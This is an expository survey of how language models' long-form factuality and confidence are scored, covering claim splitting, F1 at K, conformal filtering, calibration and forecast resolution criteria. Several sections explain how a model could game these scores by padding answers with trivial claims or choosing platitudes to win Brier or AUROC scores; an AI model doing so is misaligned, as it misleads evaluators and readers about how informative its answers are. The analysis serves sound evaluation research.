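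Splitting an answer into separate claims can remove the conditions attached to them. In one of Huang and colleagues' examples, an answer told a patient that if some tests were rare or uncommon, the doctors might recommend a specialist who knew them better. FActScore's prompt produced the claims "The tests are rare", "The tests are uncommon" and "They may recommend that you see a specialist." The first two state as fact what the answer raised only as a possibility, and the last omits when the advice applies. Dropping a condition can make a true claim false, as when "penicillin is safe unless you are allergic to it" becomes "penicillin is safe". MedScore's prompt includes an instruction to keep conditions attached. In a small hand-labelled sample, 17 of FActScore's 75 claims had lost a condition or modifier, compared with 4 of MedScore's 39.

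### How splitting affects the score

Different ways of splitting the same answers into claims produce very different scores. Huang and colleagues checked 300 medical answers, which a language model had rewritten from doctors' replies on Reddit, against medical literature.

| Method | Claims per answer | Answers with no claims extracted | Average share of claims supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 28.6 | 0% | 45% |
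| MedScore | 13.6 | 0% | 63% |
| VeriScore | 3.9 | 14.7% | 65% |

Huang and colleagues think VeriScore's score is too high because it extracts so few claims. Extracting fewer claims doesn't raise a percentage by itself, so the omitted claims must have been less likely to be supported. The averages also leave out answers from which a method extracted no claims. In a second dataset, health answers from Yahoo, 82% of VeriScore's claims came from passages that annotators labelled as containing checkable information. The figure fell to 47% when Huang and colleagues gave −1 to each checkable answer from which VeriScore extracted nothing.

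Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026), in *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, tried to split text into fewer claims that keep more of its meaning. They trained a small model to list the relationships in a sentence, such as cause, attribution and negation, before splitting it. The model produced an average of 8.1 claims per text, compared with 22.9 for FActScore's prompt. When they measured how well the final verdicts matched human labels, giving equal weight to supported and unsupported texts, their method scored 71.8 out of 100, FActScore's prompt 65.5 and VeriScore's 69.8. Splitting too little also caused errors. An earlier method that produced fewer than two claims per text caught only 8% of the unsupported answers in a set of long replies from Microsoft Copilot.

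*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) checks simple sentences whole. It represents each sentence as a network, with lines joining the people, places and things that the sentence explicitly connects. A sentence counts as complex if its network has separate pieces or a chain of more than three links. A model then checks the connections one at a time, with the full sentence as context. The paper reports the best average results among the methods it compared, across five underlying models. *TriQua* (2026) still splits sentences but attaches qualifiers to the fact they modify.

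Splitting answers into claims causes much less trouble in plain factual prose. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two people checked 410 claims extracted from biographies and texts on science and geography. Only one claim misrepresented its source, and 13 made no sense without the surrounding text. Advice, explanation and argument contain more conditions and causal links, so a method tested on biographies may do much worse on them.

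### Precision and F1 at K

The simplest score is precision, the share of checkable claims that the evidence supports. If C is the set of checkable claims in an answer and S is the number of them with support, then

precision = S / |C|

An answer that makes only one claim has perfect precision if that claim is supported. SAFE and VeriScore therefore also measure recall, meaning how close the answer comes to a target of K supported claims. VeriScore sets K at the median number of claims extracted from all the tested models' answers to the same kind of question.

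recall at K = min(S / K, 1)

F1 at K = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), or 0 if S = 0

When S is no greater than K, F1 simplifies to 2S / (|C| + K). Suppose an answer contains 20 claims, of which 8 are checkable, and 7 of those 8 are supported. Its precision is 7/8, or 88%. With K = 21, the value Song and colleagues used for a set of everyday explanations, its F1 is 14/29, or 0.48.

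Song and colleagues acknowledge that this score favours long answers. One version of GPT-3.5 averaged 56.0 out of 100 and another averaged 43.5, largely because the second wrote about half as many sentences. Since K depends on the other models in the test, an answer's score can also fall just because those models gave longer answers.

Rajendhran and colleagues' published formula replaces S / K with |C| / K, so unsupported claims also count towards recall. This can reward adding false claims. Adding four false claims to the answer with 8 checkable claims would raise its score from 0.53 to 0.58. Under VeriScore's formula, the same addition would lower the score from 0.48 to 0.42.

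### The checkable share

The evidence confirmed 7 of the 20 claims in answer A, or 35%, but readers could take its precision of 88% to mean that most of the answer was confirmed. The table compares A with two other answers.

| | Answer A | Answer B | Answer C |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | 20 | 8 | 20 |
| Checkable claims | 8 | 8 | 18 |
| Supported claims | 7 | 7 | 15 |
| Precision | 88% | 88% | 83% |
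| F1 at K = 21 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.77 |
| Checkable share of all claims | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Supported share of all claims | 35% | 88% | 75% |

Precision ranks A above C, though C has more than twice as many confirmed claims. F1 at K corrects that, but it can't distinguish A from B at any value of K, because the formula leaves out the 12 claims nobody can check. A model could therefore add any amount of vague prose to a few safe facts without lowering its score. Reports that use such a score should also give the share of claims that can be checked.

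The share of checkable claims should not become a target in itself. Song and colleagues found 2.08 verifiable claims per sentence in biographies but only 0.03 in creative stories, which don't need many. A doctor's remark that pain can be tiring is uncheckable but still worth making. The share is useful mainly for comparing answers to the same factual question.

The share of checkable claims also depends on how finely a method splits the text and on what its extractor misses. All the answers in a comparison should go through the same extractor, and somebody should read a sample of the sentences it discarded. If those sentences contain checkable details such as dates and dosages, the share is low because the extractor missed them.

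### Padding with trivial claims

Checkable claims can be worthless too. In *CORE*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out that a biography of Joe Biden could get perfect precision by repeating that he is human. They asked a chatbot to state something obviously true about the footballer Adil Rami several times in different words. It replied that he was a professional football player, was part of a squad and played in a league. They report that models trained to write like this easily exceed 80% precision.

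F1 at K gives some protection against short answers but rewards padding up to the target. If answer A gained 13 trivial claims that the extractor accepted and the evidence supported, its F1 would rise from 0.48 to 0.95 and its checkable share from 8/20 to 21/33.

When a model splits even an ordinary sentence into claims, some of them can add little information. SAFE took one sentence about Longwood House and extracted the claims that it is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums and that it is one of the best in the world. Magomere and colleagues found that FActScore's prompt produced claims such as "12 Feb. 2025 is a date".

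Jiang and colleagues' defence, CORE, selects claims before anyone checks them. It gives each claim a weight based on how surprising it is, given a short list of things true of almost any subject, such as that the person exists, breathes or is famous:

weight(claim) = −log P(claim | obvious claims)

This is close to measuring a claim's content by its improbability. CORE then picks the set of claims with the highest total weight in which no claim follows from another, so repeating a fact does not raise the score. It also drops claims that follow from the list of obvious claims.

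The selection makes the score harsher. For example, an answer might claim that Michael Collins was a pilot, that he was the Command Module Pilot, that he held this post on Apollo 11, and that he did so in 1969. Each claim follows from the next, so CORE keeps only the last. If the model wrote 1968 instead, ordinary precision would be 3/4, but CORE would give 0 because the one remaining claim is false.

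In Jiang and colleagues' tests, padding raised the ordinary precision of spoiled biographies above that of clean ones, but not when they applied CORE, a filter that targets repeated and trivial claims. CORE helped less on medical answers. Huang and colleagues applied it to MedScore's claims and found that it removed about 40% of them, both good and bad. In their hand-labelled sample, it removed the repetitions, but the share of valid claims rose only from 71.8% to 73.1%. CORE isn't designed to remove other faults, and it discarded information that should have been checked.

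Huang proposes measuring repetition separately. DecMetrics groups claims that imply one another and computes −Σ P(group) log P(group), where P(group) is the share of claims in each group. Four paraphrases of one fact score 0, and four unrelated claims score log 4. But "3.2 is a number" and "12 Feb. 2025 is a date" are unrelated, so a list of such trivia would score high. To guard against padding, a metric has to account for how informative each claim is as well as whether it repeats another.

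### Questions the material only partly answers

A chatbot that answers from a fixed set of documents often has the information to answer only part of a question. For example, a prospective student might ask whether their degree qualifies, what English score they need and whether an average of 70% is enough, when the documents cover only the first two. A good reply answers those two parts and makes no claim about the average.

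*When the Knowledge Runs Out* (Mohammadi, 2026) reports a small pilot study that scores each part of a question separately. Mohammadi wrote five three-part questions about UK immigration, international education and software, and paired each with six sets of reference material covering different parts. Across the resulting 30 cases, 50 parts are covered and 40 are not. Some of the material could lead a model to a conclusion that the material doesn't support. For example, one set states that a visa holder pays a health surcharge and that family members have the same entitlement, but not what the surcharge pays for. A model might answer that healthcare is free for all of them.

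A model judge gives every part one of six verdicts. For a covered part, the tested model can answer correctly, answer correctly but add an unsupported claim, or withhold an answer it should have given. For an uncovered part, it can rightly make no claim or make an unsupported one. Refusals on safety or policy grounds have their own verdict, so that frequent refusals don't make a model look careful.

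Under the judge's rules, a hedged claim still counts as a claim. "I don't know" is a correct response to a part of the question that the material doesn't cover, but "I don't know, but it usually depends on X" counts as an unsupported claim. A true claim also counts as unsupported if the material doesn't support it, because the test measures whether the model stays within its material. This prevents a model from getting credit for admitting ignorance when it also guesses. But it treats a labelled guess the same as a confident invention, which would be too strict for a general chatbot, where a probability attached to the claim could be useful.

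Mohammadi tested Claude Haiku 4.5 and the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, sampling each case five times. He ran them with and without an instruction to answer only from the material and point out any gaps. Claude Haiku 4.5 was also the judge, except in the last row.

| Result | Claude, no instruction | Claude, with instruction | Llama, no instruction | Llama, with instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
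| Uncovered parts with an unsupported claim | 71% | 0% | 90% | 6% |
| Covered parts left unanswered | 0% | 0% | 1% | 7% |
| Covered parts answered with an unsupported addition | 25% | 2% | 26% | 8% |
| The same, with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as judge | 56% | 17% | 41% | 19% |

The instruction nearly eliminated gap-filling, though Llama then withheld some answers it should have given. Most of the remaining errors overstated the source material. For example, "Most programmes require 6.5" became a statement that the necessary score is 6.5. A reader would have trouble noticing this error because the number is in the source.

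Model judges also have trouble checking claims in long answers. Mohammadi labelled samples of 30 parts without seeing the judge's verdicts. The chance-corrected agreement between his labels and the judge's was 0.89 before he introduced the verdict for added claims and 0.45 afterwards. Under the final rules, it was 0.52 with Haiku and 0.61 with Sonnet. He also tried RAGAS, a standard measure of how much of an answer its source supports, on 20 replies. None got a perfect score, not even the five he considered faultless, because RAGAS counts "I don't have that information" as an unsupported statement.

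One person ran this pilot and wrote its cases, rules and hand labels. It measures faithfulness to the supplied material, not truth. Its comparison of the two models also depends on which model is the judge. Without the instruction, Claude handled 10 percentage points more of the parts correctly than Llama when Haiku was the judge. When Sonnet judged the same replies, Llama was 2 points ahead, which is too small a difference to show that either model is better.

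## Calibration when the model chooses what to claim

Most readers can't check every claim in a long answer, so it helps if the model states how likely each one is to be true. The model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often the claims are true. For example, about 70% of the claims it gives a 70% probability should be true.

Calibration alone doesn't make confidence useful. Suppose 60% of a model's claims are true and it states 60% confidence in each one. The model is perfectly calibrated, but readers can't tell which claims to doubt. They also need discrimination, which means higher stated confidence for true claims than for false ones.

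### The Brier score

In 1950, the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed a score for weather forecasts that reflects both qualities. If *p* is the stated probability and *z* is 1 for a true claim and 0 for a false one, the claim's Brier score is (*p* − *z*)², and lower is better. A claim made at 90% scores 0.01 if it is true and 0.81 if it is false. The score for a set of claims is the average of their individual scores.

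Suppose a model holds that a claim has probability *q* of being true but states *p*. Its expected score is

E = *q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*²

E = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Only the first part of the second line depends on *p*, and it is smallest when *p* = *q*. The model therefore gets its best expected score by stating the probability it holds. Statisticians call any score with this property a proper scoring rule.

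Some reasonable-looking scores are not proper. If the score were the plain distance between *p* and *z*, a model that was 70% sure would do best by claiming certainty, because its expected score would be 0.7 − 0.4*p*, which is lowest at *p* = 1. The logarithmic score is proper. It assigns −ln *p* to a true claim and −ln(1 − *p*) to a false one, so it penalizes confident errors much more than the Brier score does. A false claim made at 99.99% scores 9.2 under the logarithmic score, while the Brier score never exceeds 1.

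To see why a model got its Brier score, group its claims by stated probability. Let *w* be a group's share of all the claims, *p* its stated probability, *o* the fraction of the group that is true, and *ō* the fraction of all the claims that is true. Then

Brier score = Σ *w*(*p* − *o*)² − Σ *w*(*o* − *ō*)² + *ō*(1 − *ō*)

The first sum is the calibration error. The second is discrimination, which improves the score by lowering it. The last term is the base uncertainty, which is greatest when half the claims are true and zero when all or none are true.

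For example, a model makes 60 claims at 80% confidence, of which 42 are true, and 40 claims at 30%, of which 8 are true. Its confidence is 10 percentage points too high in both groups, so the calibration error is 0.1² = 0.01. Half of the claims are true, so the base uncertainty is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The groups' accuracies of 70% and 20% give a discrimination of 0.06. The Brier score is 0.01 − 0.06 + 0.25 = 0.20.

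### How platitudes win

A model answering an open-ended question can lower the base uncertainty by choosing easier claims, whereas a weather forecaster has no influence over how often it rains. Suppose one model answers a question about Marie Curie with platitudes, such as "she was a scientist" and "her research took effort", each with 99% confidence, and 99% of them are true. Another gives dates, places and the names of colleagues, each with 70% confidence, and 70% of them are true.

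| | Platitudes at 99% | Specific claims at 70% |
|---|---|---|
| Calibration error | 0 | 0 |
| Discrimination | 0 | 0 |
| Base uncertainty | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.01 | 0.21 |

Both models are perfectly calibrated, but the one whose claims give readers almost no information gets a much better Brier score. The whole difference comes from base uncertainty, which here measures how hard the claims were, and each model chose its own claims.

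Some corrections stop the model that states platitudes from scoring higher, but they don't reward the other model for its detail. Forecasters often divide the Brier score by the base uncertainty and subtract the result from 1, which gives both models a score of zero. Another common measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen false one, counting ties as half. Both models get 0.5, the same as guessing.

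Liu and Wang (2026), in *Think Through Uncertainty*, prefer AUROC because calibration error and the Brier score can reward a model for stating its average accuracy every time. That is a good reason to report AUROC, but a model that chooses its claims can raise that score too. If it wrote fifty platitudes at 99% confidence and fifty absurdities at 1%, and all the platitudes were true and all the absurdities false, its AUROC would be perfect and its Brier score close to zero.

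A better correction compares the stated probability with the claim's prior probability *π*, the same quantity that determines its content:

score = log₂(*p*/*π*) if the claim is true, or log₂((1 − *p*)/(1 − *π*)) if it is false

This is the logarithmic score, with its sign set so that higher is better, minus what a reader would have scored by stating the prior. It is still proper, because changing *p* doesn't affect the part subtracted. A platitude with a prior of 99% scores zero if the model states 99%. Naming someone's exact birthday at 70% has an expected score of 5.1 bits if the model really has a 70% chance of being right, and naming the season at 90% has one of 1.4 bits if that probability is also accurate. An honest model with no information has an expected score of zero whatever it claims, so it gains nothing by guessing. However, somebody has to supply a prior for every claim, and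 a model can still score points for improbable facts that don't answer the question.

### Testing models on the same claims

Giving every model the same claims to rate is simpler. The base uncertainty is then identical, so any difference in the Brier score comes from calibration and discrimination. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LOVEC*, call this "iterative tagging". The original model writes an answer, and each model under test rates its confidence in each sentence in turn, from 0 to 10. They also test "free-form tagging", in which each model writes its own answer and rates its own sentences.

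Their training method uses questions about 7,919 people, places and things that came up in real conversations with chatbots, with a tenth of them held back for testing. For the tests, GPT-4o used search results to rate the factuality of each sentence from 0 to 10. On a sample of 312 sentences, its ratings correlated at 0.88 with the average of two human raters' scores.

Zhang and colleagues first taught models the format from examples, then trained them further in one of two ways. An algorithm called GRPO has the model write several answers with confidence scores and rewards it according to the logarithmic score. With DPO, the model learns from pairs of identical answers, one with the correct factuality ratings as its confidence scores and one with random wrong ones. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B on iterative tagging. The squared error is a Brier score in which the outcome can be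 any factuality rating between 0 and 1, so it isn't comparable with the 0.21 above. The last column measures how well confidence ranks the sentences by factuality, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for a perfect one.

| Source of the confidence | Squared error | Calibration error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, prompted directly | 0.108 | 0.060 | 0.09 |
| Original model, asked about each sentence separately | 0.203 | 0.221 | 0.13 |
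| Agreement among several sampled answers (LUQ) | 0.145 | 0.215 | 0.57 |
| Trained on examples only | 0.091 | 0.152 | 0.51 |
| Trained with GRPO | 0.057 | 0.025 | 0.57 |
| Trained with DPO | 0.060 | 0.050 | 0.60 |

The original model beat LUQ on both kinds of error, although its confidence barely distinguished accurate sentences from inaccurate ones. It probably rated most sentences about the same, which is the problem Liu and Wang warned about. The models trained with GRPO and DPO improved on all three measures, but the model trained only on examples had a larger calibration error than the original model prompted directly. Replacing the logarithmic reward with one based on the plain distance raised GRPO's calibration error from 0.025 to 0.108.

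Training didn't remove all the confident errors. Zhang and colleagues show an answer about *Daubert v. Merrell Dow*, a US Supreme Court case on scientific evidence. In one sentence, the model wrongly claims, with a confidence of 8 out of 10, that the ruling gave the job of evaluating experts to a panel of scientific advisers. In the last sentence of the same answer, it correctly says that the job belongs to the trial judge.

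In free-form tagging the model again chooses the sentences, and a logarithmic reward is highest for sentences whose truth is easy to predict, including platitudes tagged 10 and obvious falsehoods tagged 0. Zhang and colleagues add a small bonus for accuracy, which discourages the falsehoods but not the platitudes. They checked for such side effects and found little change in length (from 134 words to 131 with GRPO and 134 with DPO) or average factuality (from 0.72 to 0.73 and 0.74). They also measured variety in vocabulary and meaning, but none of these checks measures specificity. A model could replace "born in 1867" with "born in the nineteenth century" without much effect on any of them.

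### Scoring the reader's forecasts

Linguistic calibration avoids the problem by scoring the forecasts readers make after reading the answer. Band, Li and colleagues introduced it in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* (2024), where they call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

1. The model writes a paragraph, with phrases such as "I estimate a 30% chance that" where it is unsure.
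2. A reader who has seen the paragraph gets a question on the same subject and assigns probabilities to the possible answers.
3. A proper scoring rule compares those probabilities with the correct answer.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the model so that its paragraphs lead to better scores.

Language models stand in for the readers during training. Band and colleagues applied the method to Llama 2 7B. In both automated and human tests, the resulting model was significantly better calibrated than models trained only for factual accuracy, and its accuracy was comparable. The improvement carried over to scientific and medical questions and to biographies.

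Scoring a reader's answers to fixed questions limits the loss of detail because the model doesn't choose the questions. Suppose a reader has to say whether Marie Curie was born in Warsaw and starts at 50%. A paragraph of platitudes leaves the reader at 50%, for a Brier score of 0.25. A paragraph that gives Warsaw with a calibrated confidence of 70% lowers the expected score to 0.21, which is better. The specific paragraph did far worse than the vague one when each was scored on its own claims.

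The protection covers only the details that somebody asks about. Training on questions about birthplaces doesn't reward a model for keeping dates. The result also depends on how readers interpret the wording, and simulated readers may interpret it differently than people do. Zhang and colleagues left the method out of their comparison because confidence expressed in ordinary phrases is hard to extract and compare automatically. Their numerical tags are easier to process but don't measure whether a reader learned anything.

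### Confidence for each claim

A model's confidence may be high for one claim and low for another in the same sentence. In Liu and Wang's method, CURE, the model reasons about the question and lists its claims, each with its own confidence between 0 and 1. Training has three stages.

1. The model learns the format from about 3,000 examples. VeriScore checks the claims against search results, and a larger model corrects the confidence to above 0.8 for supported claims, about 0.5 for inconclusive ones and near 0 for unsupported ones. Further training rewards claims that are relevant, checkable and faithful to the reasoning.
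2. The model learns from pairs of answers with the same claims but different confidence, one as the model wrote it and the other corrected after fact-checking.
3. The model earns 1 − 0.6 for each true claim and −0.6 for each false one. This reward adjusts only the words of the claims, so that it won't disturb the confidence learned in stage 2.

When the trained model answers a question, the system drops every claim whose confidence is below a chosen threshold (0.8 in the main experiments) and writes the answer from the rest.

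Liu and Wang separated the stages because training for truth and calibration together worked badly. When they added a Brier term to the reward, about 95% of the model's stated probabilities ended up above 0.9. One possible reason is that the calibration term rewards the model for choosing safer claims as well as for stating its confidence honestly. The combined reward for a claim is *z* + 1 − (*z* − *p*)² − ε, where ε is a fixed charge per claim. If the model honestly states *p* = *q*, the expected reward is 1 + *q*² − ε, which increases with *q*. Consistent with this, Liu and Wang found that the calibration reward closely followed the reward for truth during training.

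CURE was more accurate than the methods it was compared with. On biographies written with Llama-3.1-8B, 65.9% of its claims were supported, compared with 45.7% for the original model and 47.1% for L2RF, an earlier method that rewards truth and detail. Its AUROC on biographies was 0.68, no better than the original model's 0.69. On FactBench, a set of questions that tend to draw out errors, its AUROC of 0.67 was the highest of the methods tested but still far from perfect. These comparisons aren't on equal terms, because each model was scored on its own claims.

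The last training stage also favours safe claims. With 0.6 subtracted for each claim, one with a 99% chance of being true has an expected reward of 0.39, and one with a 70% chance has 0.10. This can favour vague claims, as in one of the hand-written examples that Liu and Wang used to build their training data, which covers the police shooting of strikers in Chicago the day before the Haymarket Riot of 1886. The example gives a confidence of 0.4 to the claim that police killed two demonstrators and 0.95 to the "vaguer claim" that they killed "several". The expected rewards are −0.20 and 0.35, and the example's final answer accordingly reports "several" deaths. This is sensible if the number is disputed, but "several" is vague, and it is unclear whether two deaths would count.

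Liu and Wang do measure what their method leaves out. A fourth test set, FactRBench, lists the facts that a good answer should cover, and they plot accuracy against the share of those facts that answers include. CURE did better than both the original model and L2RF at all the workable settings. Raising the penalty per claim to 1.0 made the model too cautious and reduced its coverage. Users can trade coverage for accuracy without retraining by changing the confidence cutoff. Coverage is better evidence of omissions than answer length, but it may not reveal when a specific fact has become a vague one, because a judge could accept "several" as covering "two".

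### Leaving out the doubtful parts

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) train a model to consider doubtful material while it reasons but keep it out of the answer. They check the claims in each step of the model's reasoning and label the step reliable if enough of them are supported. GPT-5 then rewrites the model's answer so that it relies only on the reliable steps and adds nothing new. The model trains on the labelled reasoning and the rewritten answers until it can produce both by itself. Smaller models get further training from a larger one.

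In a check of 1,000 answers, rewriting raised the share of supported claims from 67.8% to 79.8%, and GPT-5 judged that 96% of the rewritten answers added nothing to the original reasoning and answer. Training raised the average VeriScore F1 across five test sets from 61.5 to 71.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 67.5 to 73.1 for Qwen3-14B. Methods that train a model to decline whole questions averaged only 24 to 44, because a refusal also discards the parts the model could have answered correctly.

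The trained models use the labels. When Luo and colleagues changed the labels on some steps from "unreliable" to "reliable", the answers got longer, and the opposite change made them shorter.

The answers also became much shorter, with 56% to 63% fewer tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) across three sizes of Qwen3. F1 may not reflect this loss, because its recall part stops rising at K supported claims, and Luo and colleagues set K at the median for all the models' answers. If K is 20, an answer with 50 claims, 35 of them supported, has an F1 of 0.82. Cutting it to 22 claims, 20 of them supported, raises the score to 0.95, although the reader loses 15 supported claims.

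It also does not show what kind of detail disappears. GPT-5 rewrites the answers under instructions to "downweight, soften, or omit" anything that depends on unreliable steps, and to take particular care with dates, names, numbers and places. Those details are the most likely to be wrong, and they also make up much of an answer's content. A measure of content, such as one based on prior probabilities, would show whether the shorter answers had lost padding or substance.

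### Deleting claims until a guarantee holds

Conformal filtering also removes doubtful claims, but the cutoff is set so that a stated error rate holds. For example, a developer might require that at least 90% of answers contain no false claims. Mohri and Hashimoto introduced the method in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (2024).

1. Collect a model's answers to 99 questions, split them into claims and have people check each one.
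2. Give every claim a confidence score by any method.
3. For each answer, record the score of its most confident false claim, or zero if it has none.
4. Sort the 99 recorded scores from lowest to highest and take the 90th as the cutoff. For *n* questions and a permitted failure rate α, the position is (*n* + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
5. In every new answer, delete all the claims that score no higher than the cutoff.

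The filter leaves a false claim in a new answer only if the highest confidence score among the answer's false claims is above the cutoff. If the new question comes from the same source as the other 99, that score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. There is therefore at least a 90% chance that the score is no higher than the cutoff and the filter removes every false claim.

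The guarantee holds even if the confidence scores are bad, but then the filter deletes much more. If false claims often get the highest scores, the cutoff rises until hardly anything is left, and an empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claims. The share of claims the filter keeps is therefore as important as the guarantee. Mohri and Hashimoto report guarantees of 80% to 90% while keeping most of the original output on biographies, short factual questions and mathematics.

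The guarantee is also an average over questions. A filter could succeed on 99% of questions about famous people and 81% of questions about obscure ones, and still meet a 90% target if the two kinds were equally common. In *Large Language Model Validity via Enhanced Conformal Prediction Methods*, Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024) criticize the original method for this and for deleting many accurate claims when the confidence scores are poor. Their version can accept a weaker guarantee for a particular answer to keep more of it, which gives developers some control over how much is lost. But counting the surviving claims gives a platitude the same weight as a date, and the platitude is more likely to survive. Rewriting doubtful claims in more general terms instead of deleting them, as in *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, keeps part of their content.

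### When stated confidence is backwards

Filtering by confidence keeps more of the true claims if they tend to have higher confidence than the false ones. Mason and Anand (2026) report the opposite in *Epistemic Observability in Language Models*. They asked four models with between 4 and 8 billion parameters how confident they were in their answers, and found AUROCs between 0.28 and 0.36. At 0.28, a correct answer has higher stated confidence than a fabricated one only 28% of the time. Keeping only the most confident answers would therefore tend to increase the share that are fabricated.

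Half of the test's 200 questions had no correct answer. These asked about invented people, papers, treaties and citations, or about things nobody could know, such as future events, and the right response was to decline. The result therefore shows that small models can express high confidence when a question contains a false assumption, but not that they are most confident in their errors when describing real people and events. Mason and Anand also don't explain in their methods how they turned the models' replies about confidence into scores, which makes the result harder to check.

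Mason and Anand argue that the cause is structural, and prove that a supervisor who sees only text can't tell an accurate answer from a plausible fabrication when checking is impractical. The proof assumes that the two look the same to the supervisor, so it doesn't predict that confidence will be reversed. A supervisor who knew about the reversal could trust the least confident answers most, which would raise the AUROC from 0.28 to 0.72. That is close to the 0.76 they get from token entropy, a measure of how undecided a model was about each next word. They recommend token entropy because they consider text alone inadequate.

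Zhang and colleagues' results for untrained models suggest that the reversal isn't general. When they asked models to rate sentences about real subjects, the rank correlation between confidence and factuality across three test sets was between 0.11 and 0.18 for Llama-3-8B and between 0.35 and 0.40 for Gemma-2-9B. All six correlations are weak but positive. On TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions, Llama's stated confidence had an AUROC of exactly 0.50, so it was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones, but it wasn't reversed. The models' confidence on RiskEval was also informative enough to improve their scores when somebody else applied the cutoff.

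The difference probably comes from the questions more than the models, since both studies used small models, including closely related versions of Llama. A developer who plans to filter answers by stated confidence should therefore check how reliable that confidence is on the kinds of questions users will ask, including some about things that don't exist. Neither study tested the largest models of 2026.

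## Turning a prediction into a question that can be settled

Nobody can check whether forecasts were calibrated until someone decides how each one turned out. Resolution criteria are the rules, set in advance, for making that decision. Suppose a language model answers a question about the Taiwan Strait with "tensions in the region are likely to escalate in the coming months". The sentence has no deadline, no specific event and no threshold for what counts as escalation, so almost any outcome would fit it. To score it, someone has to replace it with a question that has a definite answer.

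### What the criteria must fix

A death in a clash between Chinese and Taiwanese forces would be one sign of escalation. A question about such a death needs at least the following criteria.

| Element | Criterion | Problem it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Physical contact or gunfire between Chinese and Taiwanese military or coastguard forces kills someone. | "Clash" could mean anything from a radio warning to a battle. |
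| Threshold | At least one death | Readers could disagree about whether one is enough. |
| Source | A report by Reuters, AP or AFP that either government has confirmed the death | Each side could rely on its own state media. |
| Dates | The incident happens from 1 November 2026 to 30 April 2027, UTC. Reports count until 31 May. | "The coming months" never run out. |
| Edge cases | Accidental collisions count. A boat that capsizes during a chase, without contact, does not. | People would argue about the capsized boat afterwards. |
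| Missing source | If the agencies contradict each other or stop reporting, a person named in advance decides by 30 June. | The question could stay open for ever. |

*Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation* (Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues, 2026) includes most of these requirements in its instructions to the models that write and check questions. The writing model must include a start date, a deadline and a time zone. A separate model checks whether thresholds distinguish "at least 50%" from "more than 50%", and whether ten people who looked at the question and its source would broadly agree on the outcome.

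The source is easy to get wrong because the writer has to predict what someone else will publish. Bosse and colleagues warn against asking whether global investment in AI will pass $150 billion according to a report by "Gartner, McKinsey, or similar". Such a report might leave out that figure, come out after the deadline or never appear. A regular publication is safer, as is an event that every major newspaper would cover, such as the death of the Dalai Lama.

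Even a good source can stop providing the data needed to settle a question. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on how to resolve forecasts, considers a source that stops updating, leaves its last figure online and refers readers to a replacement. If the criteria mention only the old source, reading them literally gives an answer that everyone knows is out of date. One of Bosse and colleagues' questions became unanswerable when a US government shutdown stopped data collection. Forecasting sites usually annul such a question, meaning they cancel it without scoring any forecasts.

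### Three questions from one sentence

The sentence about tensions could become any of these questions, all covering the six months from 1 November 2026.

| Question | What it captures | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Will Taiwan's defence ministry report more Chinese military aircraft near the island than in the same months a year earlier? | Routine military pressure | Ships, cyberattacks, trade and diplomacy |
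| Will a clash between Chinese and Taiwanese forces kill at least one person? | Violence between the two sides | A blockade in which nobody dies |
| Will either side fire more than ten missiles at the other within 24 hours? | Open war | Nearly everything short of war |

The questions can also produce a "yes" for the wrong reason. Better radar could raise the aircraft count, and a careless pilot could cause a fatal collision while relations were improving.

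The missile question comes from Bosse and colleagues' instructions, which recommend replacing a large event with a specific indicator because "missile" is easier to define than "war". The question writer still has to say whether a missile aimed at the sea counts, since China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan during exercises in August 2022. A conversion can also easily change a question by accident, as in the instructions' own example, which starts with a war "before 2027" and ends with missiles "before 2025".

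The model gives a probability for each question in place of the word "likely", which should not appear in the criteria. Suppose it gives 60% for the aircraft, 4% for a death and 1% for the missiles. Then the original sentence was at most a forecast of more flights, although many readers would have taken it as a warning of violence.

The question, like the threshold, has to be chosen before the outcome is known. Otherwise, if China flies more aircraft near Taiwan but no missile kills anyone, a forecaster could cite the flights to call the prediction right, and a hostile grader could cite the lack of deaths to call it wrong. A model that writes its own criteria in advance can still make them too easy, for example by asking whether China will fly at least one aircraft near Taiwan, so somebody else needs to check that the question is worth asking.

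### Questions written by models

Writing good criteria takes people a long time, so several groups have automated it. Bosse and colleagues' system uses agents, language models that can search the web and take several steps on their own.

1. The system takes a text as a starting point, usually a news article.
2. An agent researches the subject and proposes up to seven rough questions.
3. Another agent adds definitions, dates and a source to each one.
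4. Separate agents rate its quality, its clarity and whether an agent could find the answer later. Only questions with the top rating on all three pass.
5. The system removes duplicates.

In the autumn of 2025, this process turned 2,500 texts into 14,073 questions and kept 1,499 of them, all due to resolve by the end of the year. In January 2026, three agents running Gemini 3 Pro looked up each answer, and a fourth, running Claude Opus 4.5, handled the cases where they disagreed.

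Bosse and colleagues estimate that about 96% of the questions were verifiable and unambiguous and that the system resolved about 95% correctly. Both figures come from a random sample of 100 questions that one expert forecaster resolved by hand. The expert would have annulled three of them. Bosse and colleagues start from the assumption that every possible annulment rate is equally likely, which has the effect of adding one annulled question and one sound one to the sample:

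(3 + 1) / (100 + 2) = 3.9%

The agents made four errors in the same sample, of which two were wrong answers and two were failures to annul. The same calculation gives an error rate of 5/102, or 4.9%. The sample is small, so the 95% intervals are wide, at 1.1% to 8.4% for annulments and 1.6% to 9.8% for errors.

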